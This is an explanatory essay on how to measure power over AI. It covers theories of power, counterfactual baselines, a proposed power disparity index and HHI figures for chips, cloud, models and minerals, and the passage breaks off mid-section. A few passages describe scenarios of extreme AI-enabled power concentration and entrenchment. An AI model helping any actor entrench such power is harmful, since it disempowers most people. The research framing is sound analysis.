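# How to measure who holds power over AI: ownership, control and counterfactual influence

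## What it means to hold power over AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions about hiring, lending, medical care, policing and war, and people act on their answers to questions. Power over AI is the ability to get the outcomes one wants in what these systems do and how they affect people, even against resistance. Many actors have some of this power. A chip company, a shareholder, the firm that trains a model, a ministry and a hospital can all affect the same result in different ways. Ranking them by what they own can give a different order from ranking them by how much their decisions matter, so power has to be defined before it can be measured.

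### How a system reaches the people it affects

Building a frontier system, one of the most capable AI systems available at a given time, starts with hardware. Some companies design specialised chips and others manufacture them. Data-centre operators buy the chips by the thousand, wire them together and supply the electricity and cooling. This provides compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. A developer may own its data centres or rent compute from a cloud host, a company that hires out its machines over the internet.

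Training a model takes compute, and so does running it each time someone uses it. In training, the developer's engineers feed the model large amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Further training gets the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, according to rules the developer writes. The developer can keep the parameters to itself and sell access, or it can release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Other companies then build the model into products such as a search page or a program that sorts job applications.

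*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI experts, divides the people and organisations along this chain into seven kinds: developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised systems, deployers (who put a system into a product or a workplace), infrastructure providers, governance actors (who make or enforce rules and standards), users, and affected stakeholders. Users and affected stakeholders are easy to confuse. One of the experts pointed out that when a bank turns down a loan based on an AI system's output, the user is the bank, and the applicant may never have used the system.

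### Power to do something and power over someone

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). He defined it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. A patent, a majority of votes, a stock of chips and a police force could therefore all be sources of power. Weber thought this concept very broad, and he also defined a narrower one, authority, as the probability that a given group will obey a command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it lacks authority unless they treat its demands as commands to be obeyed. Much of the power over AI looks like the bank's, because suppliers set terms that customers accept out of need for the product.

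In *The Concept of Power*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner commands passing drivers to keep to the right, and they do, nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the same cars off their usual route does have power over them. A government that orders developers to run tests they already run is like the man on the corner, however many such orders it issues. Dahl later writes the comparison between what B does and what B would otherwise have done as a difference between two probabilities, which makes it something one can try to estimate.

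Theorists disagree about whether power has to be used to count as power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) interprets definitions like Weber's and Dahl's as concerned with the actual exercise of power. It also reports the opposing view of the political theorist Steven Lukes, that power is a potential that may never be realised. Lukes's view seems safer for measurement, because a cloud host that has never cut off a customer may still be able to, but would score zero on a count of past cut-offs.

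A second dispute is about how power *to* relates to power *over*. Power to is an ability. Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, equated a person's power with their means of getting some future good. Power over is a relation between two parties, and Weber and Dahl were defining this kind of power. Some philosophers treat power over others as one ability among many, while others hold that the two phrases mean different things and that no single account will cover both. AI can affect both at once. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) uses the example of image generators. They give people with little artistic skill the power to make attractive pictures. The developer also decides which requests the generator refuses, such as those for a celebrity's face, and Lazar argues that in doing so the developer uses the model to govern its users. A technology could increase almost everybody's power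 to do things while concentrating power over people among a few, and a measure of only one kind of power would miss that.

In Lazar's account, Alice can exercise power over Bob by making his life go better or worse, by changing the options open to him, or by changing what he believes and wants. Bob doesn't have to resist for any of these to count as power. A chatbot can talk a user into a purchase without meeting any resistance, so a measure based only on open conflicts will underestimate power.

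Dahl confined his definition to relations among people and human organisations, so switching a computer off counts as power in his sense only when somebody's life goes differently as a result. Lazar argues that whoever has effective control of a system has the power exercised through it. Where a system has learned its own behaviour and works at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control, he thinks the system itself may exercise power, and he counts dialogue agents such as ChatGPT as fairly clear cases. That is contestable, since their developers can still retrain or withdraw them. The measures in use assign power to people and organisations. If Lazar is right, they will miss outcomes that depend on a system and that no human actor's choice would have altered.

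### Ownership, control, influence and dependence

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small doctors' surgery uses an AI assistant to sort the messages patients send overnight into urgent and routine. At least five parties can affect how the assistant sorts them or who bears the consequences.

An investment fund owns 40 per cent of the shares in the company that developed the model, but its shares carry no votes. The fund has *ownership*, a legal claim on an asset or its profits, with or without votes. It profits if the company does well, but it cannot dismiss a director or change how the assistant responds to a message about chest pain.

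The developer's two founders own a much smaller part of the company than the fund does, but they hold nearly all the voting shares. This gives them *corporate control*, the ability to decide what a company does through votes, board appointments or contract. The developer writes the model's rules under their direction. One of these rules, which the surgery's doctors had no part in writing, requires the model to treat every mention of chest pain as urgent.

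*Operational control* is the practical ability to run, alter, restrict or stop an AI system. Here, two companies share it. The developer's engineers can alter the model. The cloud host cannot rewrite the rule about chest pain, but it can stop the assistant by shutting down the machines the model runs on, even if it owns no shares in the developer.

The health ministry can forbid surgeries to sort messages by AI, although it neither owns nor operates anything in this example. If the assistant puts eight of every hundred messages in a different pile from the one the receptionist would have chosen, the ministry changes where those eight go by permitting the assistant when it could have forbidden it. An actor's *counterfactual influence* is the difference between what happens given its choice and what would have happened given another choice. The size of that difference depends on the baseline,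 which is the alternative situation used for comparison. If surgeries would respond to a ban by buying an old-fashioned keyword filter that sorts messages almost as the assistant does, the difference might shrink to one message in a hundred. The fund has no counterfactual influence by this test, because it could sell all its shares and every message would still go in the same pile.

In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert similarly holds that an agent has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it comes about. The word "voluntarily" distinguishes power from influence. If a careless engineer at the cloud host brings the assistant down for a morning, the engineer greatly affects the surgery, but nobody would call the accident an exercise of power. A measure of counterfactual influence includes both accidental and deliberate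 effects, so anyone using it to measure power has to ask separately whether the actor could have produced the effect on purpose.

The surgery is in the weakest position, although it uses the system every day and gains from it. Years of its records are in the assistant's format, the colleague who used to sort the messages has retired, and moving to another product would take most of a year. *Dependence* is how much one actor would lose if another withdrew what it supplies. The size of that loss depends on the actor's outside option, the best it could do without that supplier, and the surgery's outside option is poor. Dependence is specific to a pair of actors and need not be mutual, since the developer would hardly notice losing one surgery. Weber connected dependence with power when he remarked that people may submit because they have "no acceptable alternative". The same reasoning applies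 to the developer and the company that hosts its model. If the developer can move the model to a rival host overnight, the current host can cause only a few hours of disruption by shutting down the machines. Its ability to do so gives it much more power if no other host has spare capacity.

### Why the measurement matters

Most of the recent interest in these questions comes from worry about extreme cases. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that power becomes structurally entrenched, so nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The definition requires acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment together. *Acquisition* could result from uneven access to the best models or hardware, or from being better placed to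 exploit AI that everyone has. *Disempowerment* may be political, economic or military, or may limit what people can know. *Entrenchment* has the least precedent. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials who might desert them, and employers have needed workers, but Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could remove both needs.

A company could own most of the world's AI chips and still fall well short of this definition. Each component also requires its own kind of evidence: what an actor has gathered, what other people can no longer affect, and whether they could do without the actor or replace it.

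Whether AI will lead to an extreme concentration of power is an open question, but *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that it might. Large undertakings have so far needed many willing people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak), and AI workforces could make those people unnecessary. The profile also lists forces that could counteract this: laggards may catch up with the leading developer, competition may keep good models in ordinary people's hands, and AI could make governments more transparent.

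Saeri and colleagues ran the broadest survey of expert opinion on the matter. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, they ran three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated severity only for those in which they claimed expertise; 80 claimed it for power centralisation. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

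Power centralisation had a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18.0 per cent chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments continue as they are (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), and 11 per cent if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Of the whole panel, 23.5 per cent included it among the three risks that worried them most, which put it second to weapons and cyberattacks.

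These figures record what a group of specialists believes, and the researchers say they are not calibrated forecasts. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and domain experts have tended to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. The category is also much wider than Stead and Hobbs's scenario. It covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power, and a loss of 100 billion dollars is enough to count as catastrophic, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of an entrenched takeover. The researchers also asked who is responsible for dealing with each risk, not who holds power now, and they did not separate who could act from who should act or whose action would be pivotal.

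### Two families of measures

Measures of power over AI fall into two groups. The first counts what actors own, operate and control, such as chips, models, votes and access rights, to show who holds what and how unevenly. The second compares the actual situation with an alternative one to estimate what would change if an actor chose differently, and what others could do without that actor.

The second question is closer to the definitions of power. Dahl called an actor's resources the base of its power and described the base as inert until the actor exploits it. He argued that, strictly, we can learn about two actors' power by comparing their resources only to the extent that the comparison lets us infer how other people will respond. But researchers can look up records of what an actor holds, while they can never observe what would have happened otherwise. The sociologist Domhoff, in *Basics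 of Studying Power*, offers a reason to keep both questions. He treats power as an underlying trait that researchers can only infer from imperfect signs, including who benefits, who holds important positions and who wins disputes. He wants researchers to use very different types of signs so that the errors may cancel out.

The signs of power sometimes conflict. In the surgery's case, counting holdings puts the fund and the cloud host near the top and leaves out the ministry. Comparing choices instead attributes eight in every hundred messages to the ministry and none to the fund.

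## Choosing whose power, over what, and compared with what

The health ministry's score of eight messages in every hundred applied only to how surgeries sort their messages. If the question had been what surgeries pay for the assistant, the ministry's score might have been zero and the cloud host's substantial. Before collecting any figures, a researcher has to decide whose power to measure, over which outcome, during what period and compared with which alternative, because changing any of these choices can reverse a ranking.

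### Whose power

Lazar distinguishes groups, which have some internal structure such as rules for making decisions, from aggregates, which have none. Meta is a group, and Facebook's users are an aggregate. An actor can have very little power over each member of an aggregate but a lot over the whole. Lazar's example is an evenly divided electorate. Suppose ten million voters are split equally between two parties, and a chatbot makes each supporter of one party half a percentage point more likely to switch to the other. The chatbot's developer has almost no power over any particular voter, but about 25,000 people switch, which gives the other party a lead of 50,000 votes and the election.

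The same problem arises in identifying which actor holds the power. Dahl imagines a company whose top officials comply at once whenever the president announces a new policy, but the head of the sales department had first proposed every one of those policies to the president. This doesn't matter in a study of firms, but a study of people that relied on announcements would credit the wrong person.

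Treating allied firms as one actor can matter even more. If a developer can move between two cloud hosts with spare machines, neither host alone can stop the developer's model, but the two together can. Whether to count them as one actor depends on whether they coordinate, which a list of companies won't show.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds AI itself to the list of actors, beside the state, enterprises and people. It finds that AI's power is currently most obvious in selecting what people take as fact and shaping how they interpret it. If a chatbot changes what its users believe about a vaccine, that influence counts as AI's power under this scheme, but as the developer's under a scheme limited to people and organisations. Developers would therefore rank lower relative to governments when AI is counted as an actor, even though the facts are the same.

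### Over which outcome, and when

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied three kinds of decision in the city of New Haven: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' choice of candidates. For each, he looked for the people who successfully initiated proposals. The most influential people differed between areas, as the international relations scholar David Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Power over AI probably varies in a similar way. A developer decides how its model answers questions about vaccines but has no vote on a law. A chip designer can raise the cost of running every model without changing any of their answers. An army may use AI to choose targets without affecting what chatbots tell voters. So a ranking of who has the most power over model behaviour may not hold for prices, beliefs, laws or the use of force.

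Baldwin had used the same point in an earlier article, *Power Analysis and World Politics*, to explain why powerful countries so often fail to get their way. It suggests that many of them had the wrong resources for the task, like a player holding an excellent bridge hand in a game of poker, whereas the usual explanation is that they lacked the skill or will to use the resources they had. Resources can even do harm in the wrong setting, since a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with a nuclear attack would be sure to lose. A developer's hundreds of millions of users may likewise help it change beliefs but also make legislators keener to regulate it.

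Baldwin borrows from Harold and Margaret Sprout, who wanted every estimate of a country's capabilities to state who is trying to get whom to do what, and when, where and by what means. Timing matters greatly with AI suppliers. In an ordinary year, a government agency that disliked its supplier could invite bids, test the rivals and switch, so the supplier could not impose much on it. In the week of a flood, when the agency is using the supplier's system to send emergency payments, it has no time to switch and might accept almost any demand. A crisis can also strengthen the government, if emergency law lets a minister order in a day what parliament would normally debate for months. Whether the supplier or the government has more power may therefore depend on whether the estimate covers a week or a year.

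### Compared with what

At least four baselines are in use, and they give very different results for the same decision. Suppose that a developer's assistant refuses to compare the political parties' tax plans in the month before an election. Of every hundred people who ask, 20 go on to find a comparison elsewhere. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Baseline | People in 100 who would get a comparison | Difference from the actual 20 |
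|---|---|---|
| The developer is absent | 70 | 50 |
| The developer chooses otherwise | 90 | 70 |
| Its likely successor takes its place | 25 | 5 |
| Everyone affected has an equal say | 85 | 65 |

If the developer had been *absent*, people would have got used to other assistants and search engines, and most would find a comparison there. If the developer *chose otherwise*, its own assistant would answer. The second baseline is usually the most natural one for asking what is up to an actor now.

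The *successor* baseline measures how much it matters who occupies the position. Here, the company most likely to take over the developer's users has equally cautious lawyers and would refuse almost as often. A small difference on this baseline means that most of the developer's power comes from its position, and that replacing the developer would change little.

The last baseline is an *entitlement*, a standard of what people are owed. In the example, the users would have voted for comparisons that link to each party's own documents. Choosing this standard is a moral judgement, so two researchers could agree on every fact and still report different numbers. Applying it only to results can also mislead. If the users had wanted the assistant to refuse, the difference would have been close to zero, even though none of them had any say. A measure of equal say therefore has to compare shares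 in the decision as well as results.

The choice of baseline can also change which actor ranks as more powerful. Suppose an election commission had warned developers that a biased comparison might break the law. If it withdrew the warning, some developers would start to answer, and the number of people in a hundred who get a comparison would rise by 40, to 60. When each actor is compared with its own other choice, the developer scores 70 and the commission 40. Now suppose the commission's next head would withdraw the warning. When each actor is compared with its successor, the commission still scores 40, but the developer scores only 5.

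### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, including Lazar (2025), is the most developed attempt to build such choices into one scheme for AI. They think it is futile to look for one number for, say, a technology company's total power over governments, universities and communities, because power over others is a relation between two actors. Their index would instead describe each pair of actors separately, and in each direction.

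The description of a pair comes mostly from Dahl. It starts with an actor's *bases*, or resources, and its *means* of exploiting them, such as a threat or a promise. The *scope* is the set of the other actor's responses that it can affect. Dahl's difference between two probabilities gives the amount of power:

M = P(x if A does w) − P(x if A does not do w)

Here, w is something A does, x is B's response, and P is a probability. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so M is 0.98. M is negative when A's action makes the response less likely. A father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and so causes him to go swimming instead, has a kind of power over him.

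Kim and colleagues call this amount the *degree*. They add two costs, which gives a list of six components, or vector, for A's power over B: (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B). The vector omits *domain*, the number or importance of the other actors subject to A, because the index would describe A's relation to each of them separately.

This example fills in the vector, again with invented entries and probabilities. Suppose a benefits agency uses a developer's model to draft letters to claimants. The developer wants the agency to adopt a new version without its usual two months of tests, and the agency wants the developer to let in outside auditors.

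| Component | Developer over agency | Agency over developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | The model, and a contract that lets the developer retire old versions | A large budget, and legal authority over suppliers |
| Means | Gives 30 days' notice that the old version will stop | Makes an audit a condition of renewing the contract |
| Scope | Whether the agency tests the new version first | Whether the developer admits auditors |
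| Degree | Chance of skipping the tests rises from 10 to 70 per cent: 0.6 | Chance of admitting auditors rises from 50 to 90 per cent: 0.4 |
| Cost to A | Some risk of losing the contract | Delay, and fewer bidders |
| Cost to B | Wrong letters, and staff time to correct them | Fees, and four months of engineers' time |

A score of 0.6 against 0.4 doesn't show that the developer has more power, because the two figures concern different responses. Dahl illustrated the problem with two examples. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave for New York, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without being ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. Kim and colleagues accept this difficulty but leave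 open the possibility of adding up an actor's vectors into an overall profile.

The cost to B also needs a clearer definition. Kim and colleagues define it in their text as the cost of complying with A's demand, but in the caption to their diagram as the cost of refusing. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. A high cost of refusing helps to explain why the agency gives in, and is close to dependence. Some theorists take a high cost of complying as a sign of greater power, since it is harder to make somebody do something that costs them more.

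The proposed actors are academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Civil society includes the general public, charities and campaign groups, so a rejected loan applicant and a well-funded lobby would share one score. Chip designers, cloud hosts and model developers all belong to the technology sector, so the index would miss the power one of them has over another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of the groups is uniform, and suggest that a final version could divide the technology sector into, for example, ten actors. The division would also matter for baselines, because replacing one developer with another may change little, whereas there is no obvious replacement for the whole technology sector.

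The index is a framework. Kim and colleagues propose that panels of experts choose its indicators, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have done this and published scores. They do conclude that the largest disparities are emerging between the technology sector and everyone else, to the sector's advantage, citing falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of highly capable models. The conclusion may be right, but all three are changes in the bases of power. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also strengthen universities, governments and small firms, so it's hard to know who has gained most without some estimate of degree.

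### Issues that never come up

Dahl's New Haven study looked at who got proposals adopted or defeated. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this overlooked a second "face" of power, which is keeping an issue from ever being considered. If a developer privately convinces officials that outside audits would leak its secrets, nobody drafts an audit law for it to defeat. In 1974, Steven Lukes added a third face, in which one actor gets its way by changing what another wants. A company whose assistant gradually persuaded the public that audits were pointless would not need to talk to the officials.

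Baldwin disputes the many accounts that treat these arguments as a refutation of Dahl's concept. An official who would have drafted a law and now doesn't is doing something he would not otherwise do, so Dahl's definition covers the case. Baldwin thinks the dispute was about how to detect power, and that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of six working measures in the New Haven study. Although Dahl has a reputation for recognizing only one face of power, he had once shown how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Lukes has since accepted that Dahl's 1957 concept covers the second and third faces, though he considers it too broad to have guided the research in New Haven.

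Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, also criticized Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a "nondecision." He found it suggestive but argued that nobody had made it into a useful analytic tool and that it confused covert control with a more general bias in a political system. That confusion matters for AI because a legislature may ignore audits whether a developer arranged it or its members simply find the subject dull, and the developer exercises power only in the first case.

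In principle, the AI Power Disparity Index can represent both faces of power. The scope can include whether the agency proposes an audit rule, and the degree is then how much the developer changes the chance that it does. The definition of power that Kim and colleagues adopt also covers effects on people's predispositions to act, which can include changes in their preferences. Finding data is difficult, because a law that nobody proposed has no voting record. Kim and colleagues mention counting an actor's press releases as a sign of its influence on the agenda, and concede that this is imperfect. The count would miss private conversations with officials.

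The vector has more trouble with a related case, in which an agency drops its plan for audits because it expects the developer to object, before the developer has said or done anything. Dahl's 1957 formula compares A doing something with A not doing it, and here A, the developer, has done nothing. In 1976 Dahl changed his definition so that A's preferences could be the cause, which made such anticipated reactions easier to include. Kim and colleagues use a later version of this definition, so their index should count the case, but the box for means would be empty.

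Lukes originally held that A exercises power over B only by damaging B's interests. In 2005 he admitted that this was a mistake, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. An assistant that persuades a smoker to quit can therefore exercise power over him. Lukes still required that power benefit A, which Baldwin thinks would exclude parents who bankrupt themselves to send their children to college. Dahl instead defined power and interests separately, which still lets one describe any connection between them. For AI, this means first measuring an assistant's effect on its users, then asking who was better off.

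### Luck and unused power

The political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. An actor can get everything it wants because others happen to want the same thing, like Dahl's man on the street corner. Keith Dowding extended the idea to *systematic luck*, in which a group predictably gets what it wants because of how its society works. If a government wants economic growth badly enough to approve every data centre, the companies that build them will do well without having to lobby.

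Used carefully, the index separates power from luck. Suppose the benefits agency would renew its contract with the developer whatever the developer did. The developer's degree of power over the renewal is then zero, even if it has a huge budget and a dozen lobbyists pressing for renewal. Anyone who looked only at the bases and means would think it very powerful. Signs of power that record who benefits, such as Domhoff's, can also make luck look like power. So can the entitlement baseline, because a lucky actor may get far more than an equal say would give it. Those measures are still useful for judging whether an arrangement is fair, but they don't show that the lucky party caused it.

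Power that an actor never uses is a worse problem for the index. Lukes counts it, and Peter Morriss, who treats power as an ability, would too. Kim and colleagues deliberately limit the index to "episodic" power, which an actor exercises, and leave out "dispositional" power, the capacities it has whether or not it uses them. Yet they define degree as the extent to which A *can* change what B does, which sounds like a capacity. If the index covers only exercised power, the developer's ability to cut off the agency gets no entry until the developer uses it. If capacities count, researchers could estimate what the agency would do if the developer threatened to leave, and enter that.

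The second seems the better reading for AI, where some of the most serious acts may have no precedent. The political scientist John Mearsheimer objects that power in Dahl's sense can be measured only after the outcome. Baldwin replies in *Power and International Relations* that this is wrong, and that what an actor could do can be assessed in advance, though with difficulty, if one states what it would be trying to get others to do. Baldwin is right about the concept, but in practice an estimate of how a government would respond to a threat that nobody has made may be little better than a guess.

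### Resources and single scores

Baldwin's main warning is against treating resources as if they were power, a mistake Morriss calls the "vehicle fallacy". Whether an architect has enough materials depends on whether he plans a birdhouse or a cathedral. Similarly, 10,000 AI chips might be plenty for running a model that sorts a country's tax returns but far too few for training a frontier system, and they would hardly help a company change a court's mind.

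Baldwin is equally sceptical of adding different kinds of power into one total. Money lets people compare the value of a haircut and a car, but politics has no such common measure, and he compares ranking states by overall power to ranking golfers, swimmers, archers and weightlifters by overall athletic ability. Such rankings tend to rest on an unstated standard. The theorist Kenneth Waltz ranked states by population, territory, wealth, military strength and more without saying how to score them, and Baldwin suspected that Waltz's standard throughout was the ability to win wars. A ranking of AI powers by compute similarly assumes that training and running large models is what counts, which may be a good assumption for only some outcomes.

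Kim and colleagues share much of this scepticism and cite Baldwin for it, but they argue for an index partly by praising the Human Development Index, which became influential because it reduces a complicated subject to a single measure. Anyone publishing an AI index would be tempted to do the same, since journalists and ministers will want to know who came first.

Baldwin still sees a use for counting resources. He thinks a country with a large economy can probably influence more people on more issues than a country with a small one, other things equal. He also considers the best-known index of national power, from the Correlates of War Project, more useful than most because scholars have usually applied it to military questions. But he wants researchers to stop looking for a universal ranking and measure how power is distributed over particular issues and among particular actors. Counts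 of chips, models and users can help with that, once it is clear which outcome these resources are supposed to affect.

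## Measuring shares of chips, compute, models and users

A researcher starts with a count of holdings, calculates each actor's share of the total, and then summarises how unequal the shares are. Deciding what the total includes is harder than the arithmetic, which is simple, and often affects the result more.

### From a list of holders to one number

Suppose a health department wants to measure how concentrated the market is for hosting its hospitals' AI assistants. It first *draws the market* by deciding which services count as substitutes for each other, and settles on all the hosting that hospitals buy from outside companies. It then *collects shares*, which could be of revenue, machines or messages. An industry report gives company A 40 per cent of the revenue, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent, and groups the other 20 per cent as "others".

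The simplest summary is the *top-k ratio*, the combined share of the k largest holders. Here the top-three ratio is 80 per cent. But it would also be 80 per cent if A had 78 per cent and B and C had 1 per cent each, and that market would be much closer to a monopoly. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI) tells the two apart because it squares each share before adding them up, which gives large holders extra weight:

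HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first holder's share in per cent, and n is the number of holders. The index runs from near 0, when many small holders divide the market, to 10,000, when one holder has the whole market. A, B and C contribute 1,600 + 625 + 225 = 2,450. In the lopsided market they would contribute 6,086.

If the *unreported remainder* of 20 per cent belongs to hundreds of tiny companies, the squares of their shares add almost nothing. The report would have listed any company bigger than C, so the remainder can't all belong to one company, which would add 400. The most concentrated possibility is one company with 15 per cent and another with 5, which adds 250. So the HHI is between 2,450 and 2,700.

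Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the *effective number*, the number of holders with equal shares that would produce the same index. Here it is between 3.7 and 4.1, so this market is about as concentrated as one split equally among four companies.

Now suppose the department also counts hospitals that run open-weight models on their own machines, and that this raises the total by a quarter. A's share falls to 32 per cent, B's to 20 and C's to 12. Their contribution to the index drops from 2,450 to 1,568, although no company has lost a customer.

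A regulator might treat those two results very differently. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission use the HHI when they review mergers, and their 2023 guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, which is equivalent to about 5.6 equal companies. The 2010 guidelines set the line at 2,500, or four equal companies. Akimitsu (2026), published in *Artificial Intelligence* in August, still gave 1,800 as the agencies' current threshold. The threshold is meant for judging mergers and has no special meaning for power over AI.

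Treating two holders as one always raises the index by twice the product of their shares. If A bought C, the department's original figure would rise by 2 × 40 × 15 = 1,200. The index also rises when a researcher groups companies by country or newspapers by owner, which explains some of the most striking results in this field.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, put the steps that go into an AI system on this scale, from the minerals in chips to the use of finished models. Other researchers had usually reported each step in its own units, which made the steps hard to compare. Akimitsu's figures are as of July 2026.

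The method squares only the shares of holders that a source names, so each result is a lower bound. Every figure has one of four confidence labels. A *measured* value comes from an official statistic or a primary count, and a *derived* value is calculated from measured ones. A *modelled* value is based on a documented estimate. A *proxy* is used in place of the quantity of interest, such as cloud companies' revenue in place of the machines they have installed.

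| Step | Holders | Leading share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Companies | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Companies | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Companies | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Companies | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Companies | 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
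| Gallium production | Countries | 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working chip. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only one company, ASML, makes them.

The packaging figure is easy to check because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market, and 90² is 8,100. The other 10 per cent could add at most 100 points. An error in TSMC's share would change the figure much more, since 85 per cent would give 7,225 and 95 per cent would give 9,025. The 90 per cent is a market analyst's estimate, so "close to a monopoly" is about as precise as we can be.

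Akimitsu gives no Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI chips but estimates that one company supplies 86 per cent of them. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share at 83 per cent of sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so squaring either figure gives a lower bound, 7,396 for the first and 6,889 for the second.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among models and cloud companies, which regulators have scrutinised most, and severe further up the supply chain. The rows for companies support that conclusion. The rows for minerals give it weaker support because they count countries rather than companies, and many separate refiners may share China's 99 per cent of gallium. Treating these refiners as one makes sense for a foreign buyer when the Chinese state acts for all of them, as it did when it banned gallium exports to the United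 States in 2024, but it makes less sense for a buyer inside China.

Shares at successive stages can also show where a strong position came from. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves, mines 78 per cent of the graphite and processes 93 per cent. Akimitsu found that concentration increased from reserves to mining for every mineral with reported reserves, and again from mining to refining for every mineral with figures for both. Countries probably built these positions and did not get them from geology alone. If so, other countries could build refineries too, though this would take years.

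### Companies and countries

Akimitsu's sharpest contrast is between the concentration of frontier model production by developer and by country. The HHI across developers was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to some 20 developers of equal size. The HHI across countries was 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026, and the 2026 figure is equivalent to fewer than two countries of equal size.

The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give exactly 5,539, and moving two models from the first country to the second would cut it to 4,934. The last complete year, 2025, is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that year's sample, and American ones released 68. The squares of those two shares add up to about 4,040, and the remaining 17 models could add little more than 100. The total is more than eight times the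 figure by developer but well below the 2026 figure.

Both indices count releases, so a model with hundreds of millions of users has the same weight as one that hardly anybody has tried. The index by country measures power only to the extent that a government can direct the developers in its territory. If it can't, the index's value of 4,040 reflects only where developers have their headquarters.

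### Use, users and revenue

Akimitsu's paper is a single-author preprint. The data and code are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations, but some of the inputs are weak. The weakest is probably the figure of 1,149 for model use, which comes from one day of data (20 July 2026) on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models.

On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 and American developers had 33 per cent. Worldwide use of AI probably doesn't divide the same way, because OpenRouter's figures leave out questions typed into ChatGPT and use by companies that have their own contracts with developers. People may also choose a routing service because they want to switch between models, so their use is probably more spread out than everyone else's. Akimitsu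 labels the figure a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform, but the paper still concludes that the model layer is the least concentrated.

A single developer with more than about 42 per cent of all use would push the index above 1,800 by itself. Whether any developer has that much is unknown. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but no public source appears to count every large developer's users using the same definition. Even a full count would be hard to use in an HHI, because many people use several assistants, so the shares would add up to more than 100 per cent. It would also give someone who asks one question a month the same weight as a programmer who runs a model all day.

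Revenue avoids the double counting, since each dollar goes to one seller at a time, but revenue shares can go out of date within months. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Revenue also leaves out free use, which matters when measuring whose models shape what people believe.

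### Who owns compute and who uses it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and capabilities, has the most detailed public estimates of who owns AI chips. It bases them on chip makers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' spending. It converts every chip into *H100-equivalents*, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. The conversion uses a chip's maximum rate of simple arithmetic, so it ignores differences in memory and software that affect how useful the chip is for a given job.

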